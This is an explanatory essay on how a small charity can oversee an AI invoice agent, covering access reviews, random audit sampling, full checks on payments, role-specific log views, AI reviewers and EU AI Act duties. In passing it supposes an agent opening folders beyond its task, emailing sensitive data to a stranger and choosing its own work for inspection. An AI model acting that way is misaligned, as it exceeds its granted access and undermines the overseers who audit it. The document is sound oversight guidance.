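In a periodic access review, a manager checks a list of permissions and confirms or removes each one. The University of Utah's *Access Reviews* describes a typical procedure. Every four months, managers receive a list of employees with elevated access to certain systems, including people who have left. They decide whether each person's access suits the job, remove any access that does not, and sign off on the list.

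Regulations on company accounts, banking and health data require access reviews, as Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*. In a large organisation, hundreds of managers may have to review more than 100,000 permissions between them.

Reviewers seem to remove very few permissions. Baumer and colleagues cite a real case in which reviewers removed 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. The ten access specialists interviewed for the study estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. The organisation in the real case may have had fewer excessive permissions than most, but it would need to have had far fewer for 1.2% to be the right share to remove. Neither figure shows how many managers approved permissions without looking at them.

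Managers have good reasons to leave permissions alone. If a manager wrongly removes someone's access, that person complains within a day and everyone knows who made the mistake. If the manager wrongly confirms a permission, it may cause no trouble for years, and every earlier reviewer confirmed it too. Requiring people to justify their decisions doesn't necessarily help. When one specialist's organisation required a written note for each permission, one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

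### What changes reviewers' decisions

Baumer and colleagues tested whether preselected answers change what reviewers do. They had 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of the department gave enough information to identify them. One group saw every permission already marked "accept", another saw every one marked "reject", and a third group had no preselected answers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

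| | Nothing preselected | "Accept" preselected | "Reject" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Permissions removed, out of 160 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive permissions removed, out of 80 | about 60 | about 59 | about 64 |
| Needed permissions removed, out of 80 | about 8 | about 7 | about 13 |

Preselecting "reject" made people remove more permissions, but staff needed about half of the extra permissions removed. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Even with nothing preselected and all the answers on one page, people left about a quarter of the excessive permissions in place. Real reviewers may well do worse, because they have worse information and removing access will annoy their colleagues.

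The six people who took six minutes or less averaged 77% on the study's accuracy measure, below the 87% they would have scored by leaving every permission untouched. The average across all participants was 91%. Participants judged their own performance fairly well (the correlation with accuracy was 0.61), unlike the programmers whose confidence was nearly the same for defects they had fixed and defects they had missed. Baumer and colleagues therefore suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did.

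There is less evidence for other improvements. The specialists expected clearer descriptions to help a great deal with reviewers' lack of knowledge and with mistakes, but the experiment did not test this. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) tested a redesigned review screen with 340 participants. The new screen made people faster in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. Better displays of agents' work have likewise improved speed more than accuracy.

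Baumer and colleagues also suggest limiting some reviews to new or changed permissions. This would save time, but if a manager wrongly confirmed the agent's access to Payroll in the first review, those limited reviews would not show it again. The charity could review changes every quarter and the full list once a year.

A last-used date is another plausible aid, which neither study tested. It would help the manager find permissions that the agent has never needed. But it could mislead if the agent has overreached, because a folder that the agent opened without good reason would look like one it needs. Showing the task beside the date would reduce that risk. A review of the charity's agent might look like this:

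| The invoice agent can ... | How it got this access | Last used | Manager's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the invoice folder | Original setup | Today, for the June invoices | Keep |
| read old catering contracts | One-off job in February | 14 February, for that job | Remove |
| read the trustees' minutes | Joined the shared calendar group in May | Never | Remove |
| email any address | Original setup | Yesterday, to a registered supplier | Limit to the register |

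The list has to include the agent. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* checks for former employees by comparing access lists with the staff list from its personnel system. An agent was never on the staff list, so this comparison can't show when its access should end. The charity should name a person who answers for the agent's account, and give any permission for a one-off job an end date.

### Checking whether the review works

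*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the share of permissions that reviewers remove. If five people have five permissions each and a review removes two of the 25, the share is 8%. ISACA suggests considering less frequent reviews if the current ones lead to few or only minor changes.

That could be a mistake if the reviewers are approving everything without looking, which would also produce a low share. A planted error can distinguish the two cases. Before the review, the contractor could give the agent access to an empty folder named "Disciplinary hearings" and see whether the manager removes that access. If the manager confirms it, the low share is not reassuring.

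### Auditing actions by sample

An agent may make thousands of tool calls a month, too many for anyone to read, so an auditor can check a random sample instead. The sample size depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how often the reviewer notices them.

If 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer recognises every wrong one, a random sample needs at least 299 actions to have a 95% chance of including a wrong one. Each sampled action has a 99% chance of being fine, so the chance that all 299 are fine is 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.

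If the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong actions, each action in the sample has a 0.5% chance of leading to a finding, and the auditor needs 598. The general formula, rounded up, is:

sample size = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of actions that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer recognises)

| Share of actions that are wrong | Reviewer recognises all | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
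| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

It is realistic to assume that a reviewer recognises only half of the wrong actions, since people in the trace experiments recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 299 actions, the auditor has good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, but if the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong actions, the same result is good evidence only that fewer than 2% are.

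The formula treats every wrong action as equally easy to recognise, which is unlikely. A reviewer who notices every wrong amount but never a wrong email address could check 10,000 actions without finding a single wrong address. The auditor can check which errors a reviewer misses by planting a few of each kind in a test copy of the records and counting how many of each the reviewer catches.

The auditor should also sample whole tasks instead of single tool calls, because a logged email to Northgate is hard to judge without the invoice and the register entry. But the charity processes only about forty invoices a month, so it would take more than seven months to reach 299 invoices. For a small organisation, a monthly sample can reveal common problems but is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

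Software should choose the sample at random, because a manager may avoid complicated cases and an agent should not select its own work for inspection. Even a random sample cannot include actions missing from the log.

### Why some actions need a full check

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but it is poor at finding a particular one. If one of the forty payments is wrong, a random sample of ten has a 25% chance of including it. If the agent made 3,000 tool calls in March and one of them emailed the supplier register to a stranger, a random sample of 299 calls has about a 10% chance of including it.

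These odds are acceptable when the worst outcome is a misfiled invoice, but not when a single action could cost the charity thousands of pounds or expose everyone's bank details. The charity should therefore check every payment, every deletion, every email to an unregistered address, and every change to bank details or to the agent's own permissions. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. A full check after the money has gone would find the error but might not recover the money.

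A manager who recognises only half of the wrong payments they see will miss the other half even if they check every payment. Software can compare all forty account numbers with the register without errors from fatigue, which leaves the manager time to check things that software can't, such as whether the event took place.

Reviewers can sample routine searches and views of ordinary invoices, but the full check should also include any access to sensitive folders such as Payroll.

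### Who should check what

No single person at the charity can do all of this. The manager knows whether a payment has a proper purpose, a plausible amount and the right recipient, but can't easily tell whether the log is complete. The contractor can confirm that the log is complete and that the limits work, but can't judge whether a payment was proper without knowing details such as who catered the spring reception. Someone independent of both should test whether their checks work.

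Shi and DiFranzo propose a different view of the record for each role, with the same identifier for an action in every view so that people can be sure they are discussing the same event. Applied to the charity, their proposal might look like this:

| Reader | What the view contains | A question it should help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Steps with consequences, and the current state of the work | Should we pay this account? |
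| IT contractor | Every step in detail, including errors | Did the system block what it should have blocked? |
| Independent auditor | Versions of the policy, model and surrounding software, the agent's access, approval points and any overrides | Did the manager and the contractor do their checks properly? |
| Northgate Catering | Only the action that affects Northgate, the reason for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected | Why does the charity have a new bank account for us? |

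The last row is easy to forget because Northgate never asked for the agent and has no access to it, but it would be the one waiting for its £2,400. Separate views also limit how much each person learns about others. Shi and DiFranzo warn that more logging can become surveillance without giving anyone a better way to correct a mistake. They have not tested the separate views with users.

The auditor should test the checks directly. At the charity, the auditor could take a random twenty of the requests the manager has ruled on, decide each one without seeing the manager's decision, and then compare the answers. They could also ask the agent to do something the rules forbid, and delete an entry from a copy of the log to see whether the contractor's completeness check finds the gap. A small charity might give this work to its outside accountant, with technical help from someone other than the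 contractor who set up the agent.

Each of these duties needs a named person with defined powers. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. An organisation should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they contact next, and what happened when the system misbehaved. If the manager finds an unexplained email on a Friday evening, they need to know whether they may switch off the agent themselves.

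### Why not leave it to engineers?

An organisation could have engineers review the agent instead of finance staff. Engineers can read the raw log, so nobody has to translate it and risk leaving something out. They also know how permissions combine and what a failed call looks like. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed far more hidden defects than beginners, whereas the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study often failed to apply what they knew to an analysis written by an AI.

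This is a strong argument for having engineers check the technical parts, but a much weaker one for having them check payments and access decisions, where the important facts are often not in the log. The contractor could confirm that the agent followed every rule and still approve payment for an event that the charity had cancelled. NHIMG's *Access reviews are becoming standard but manual reviews still dominate* recommends that business owners be responsible for access decisions and security teams for the process and the evidence. Otherwise the IT department approves access whose purpose it can't fully judge. Engineers also get tired of prompts. Practitioners who approved requests by default admitted this to Salerno and colleagues.

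### Why not leave it to another AI model?

The case for an AI reviewer is harder to rebut. A model can compare all 3,000 calls in March with the task, instead of just a sample, and do it again in April just as thoroughly, at a price a small charity can afford. In some experiments, people miss about half of the errors. If a model missed only a tenth, insisting on human review could make the results worse.

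The main objection to having a model check the agent is that it may miss the same things. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker shares the agent's blind spots when it uses the same model, evidence and objective. If the agent accepted the address on Northgate's invoice as genuine, a second copy of the model reading the same invoice would probably accept it too. A different company's model helps only partly if it relies on the same incomplete record.

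A second reviewer adds more when its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If a manager and a model each miss half of the errors, together they miss only a quarter if their misses are unrelated, but still half if they miss the same ones. It is seldom easy for outsiders to confirm that a checker is independent. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 4 gave clear evidence that the checker was independent of the system it checked.

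AI review also leaves staff with the problem of understanding the review itself. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and warns that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The charity's manager would have to decide whether to believe a model's statement that the agent's work was fine.

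These concerns don't rule out AI reviewers. Shi and DiFranzo accept automated checks for low-stakes actions that are easy to reverse, and ask for stronger separation when the consequences are serious. They also want developers to state what happens if a check fails.

At the charity, a model could read everything and flag suspicious items for the manager, while ordinary software compared the payments with the register. The manager would still decide on the payments and would check a random sample of the tasks the model had not flagged, because otherwise nobody would know what it was missing. The manager would also remain answerable to the trustees, who can question a manager and require a correction but can do little to hold a model accountable.

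### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates both providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its rules on records and oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Some systems in these areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

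An agent that ranked job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that prepared payments to caterers probably would not, even at a charity inside the EU. Many of the office agents that finance managers have to check may therefore fall outside these rules.

Three articles matter most here:

- **Record-keeping.** Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the purposes of these logs, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.
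- **Human oversight.** Providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do so must be in a position to understand its abilities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly.
- **Deployers' duties.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think that, even when they follow the instructions, it may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives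 before using such a system at work.

The phrase "under their control" could matter a great deal for agents that run on a supplier's computers, because if the supplier holds the only log, the deployer may have nothing to keep. A department head should settle who will control the log before signing the contract.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start for high-risk uses under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents, the exemption may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design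 change.

Organisations that supply or use AI, including agents of every kind, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

### Whether the overseer must be able to understand the record

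None of these three articles explicitly requires that the person overseeing a system can read its log. Article 14 comes closest, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody can monitor an agent properly from a record they don't understand. But the article refers to the system's abilities, limits and output, and an agent's output could mean a polished final message rather than the log. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Those instructions would help a trained reader, but the logs themselves could still be hard to read.

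An organisation could also meet the competence requirement by choosing a different overseer. If the head of recruitment can't read the log, the organisation might train them, ask for a clearer display or appoint an engineer who can already read it. The engineer would understand the log but might not notice that the agent had rejected a well-qualified nurse for a gap in employment.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. Shi and DiFranzo describe it as applying governance across the whole life of an agentic system. The framework is voluntary, so it can encourage organisations to give overseers a record they understand but can't oblige them to. The legibility principle in the Singapore Consensus can't oblige them either, because the Consensus is a scientific statement, not a policy document.

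For now, a manager who wants a readable record is more likely to get one through a contract than from a regulator. The charity could require its supplier to show the recipient's address for every email the agent sends, and where the agent found that address.
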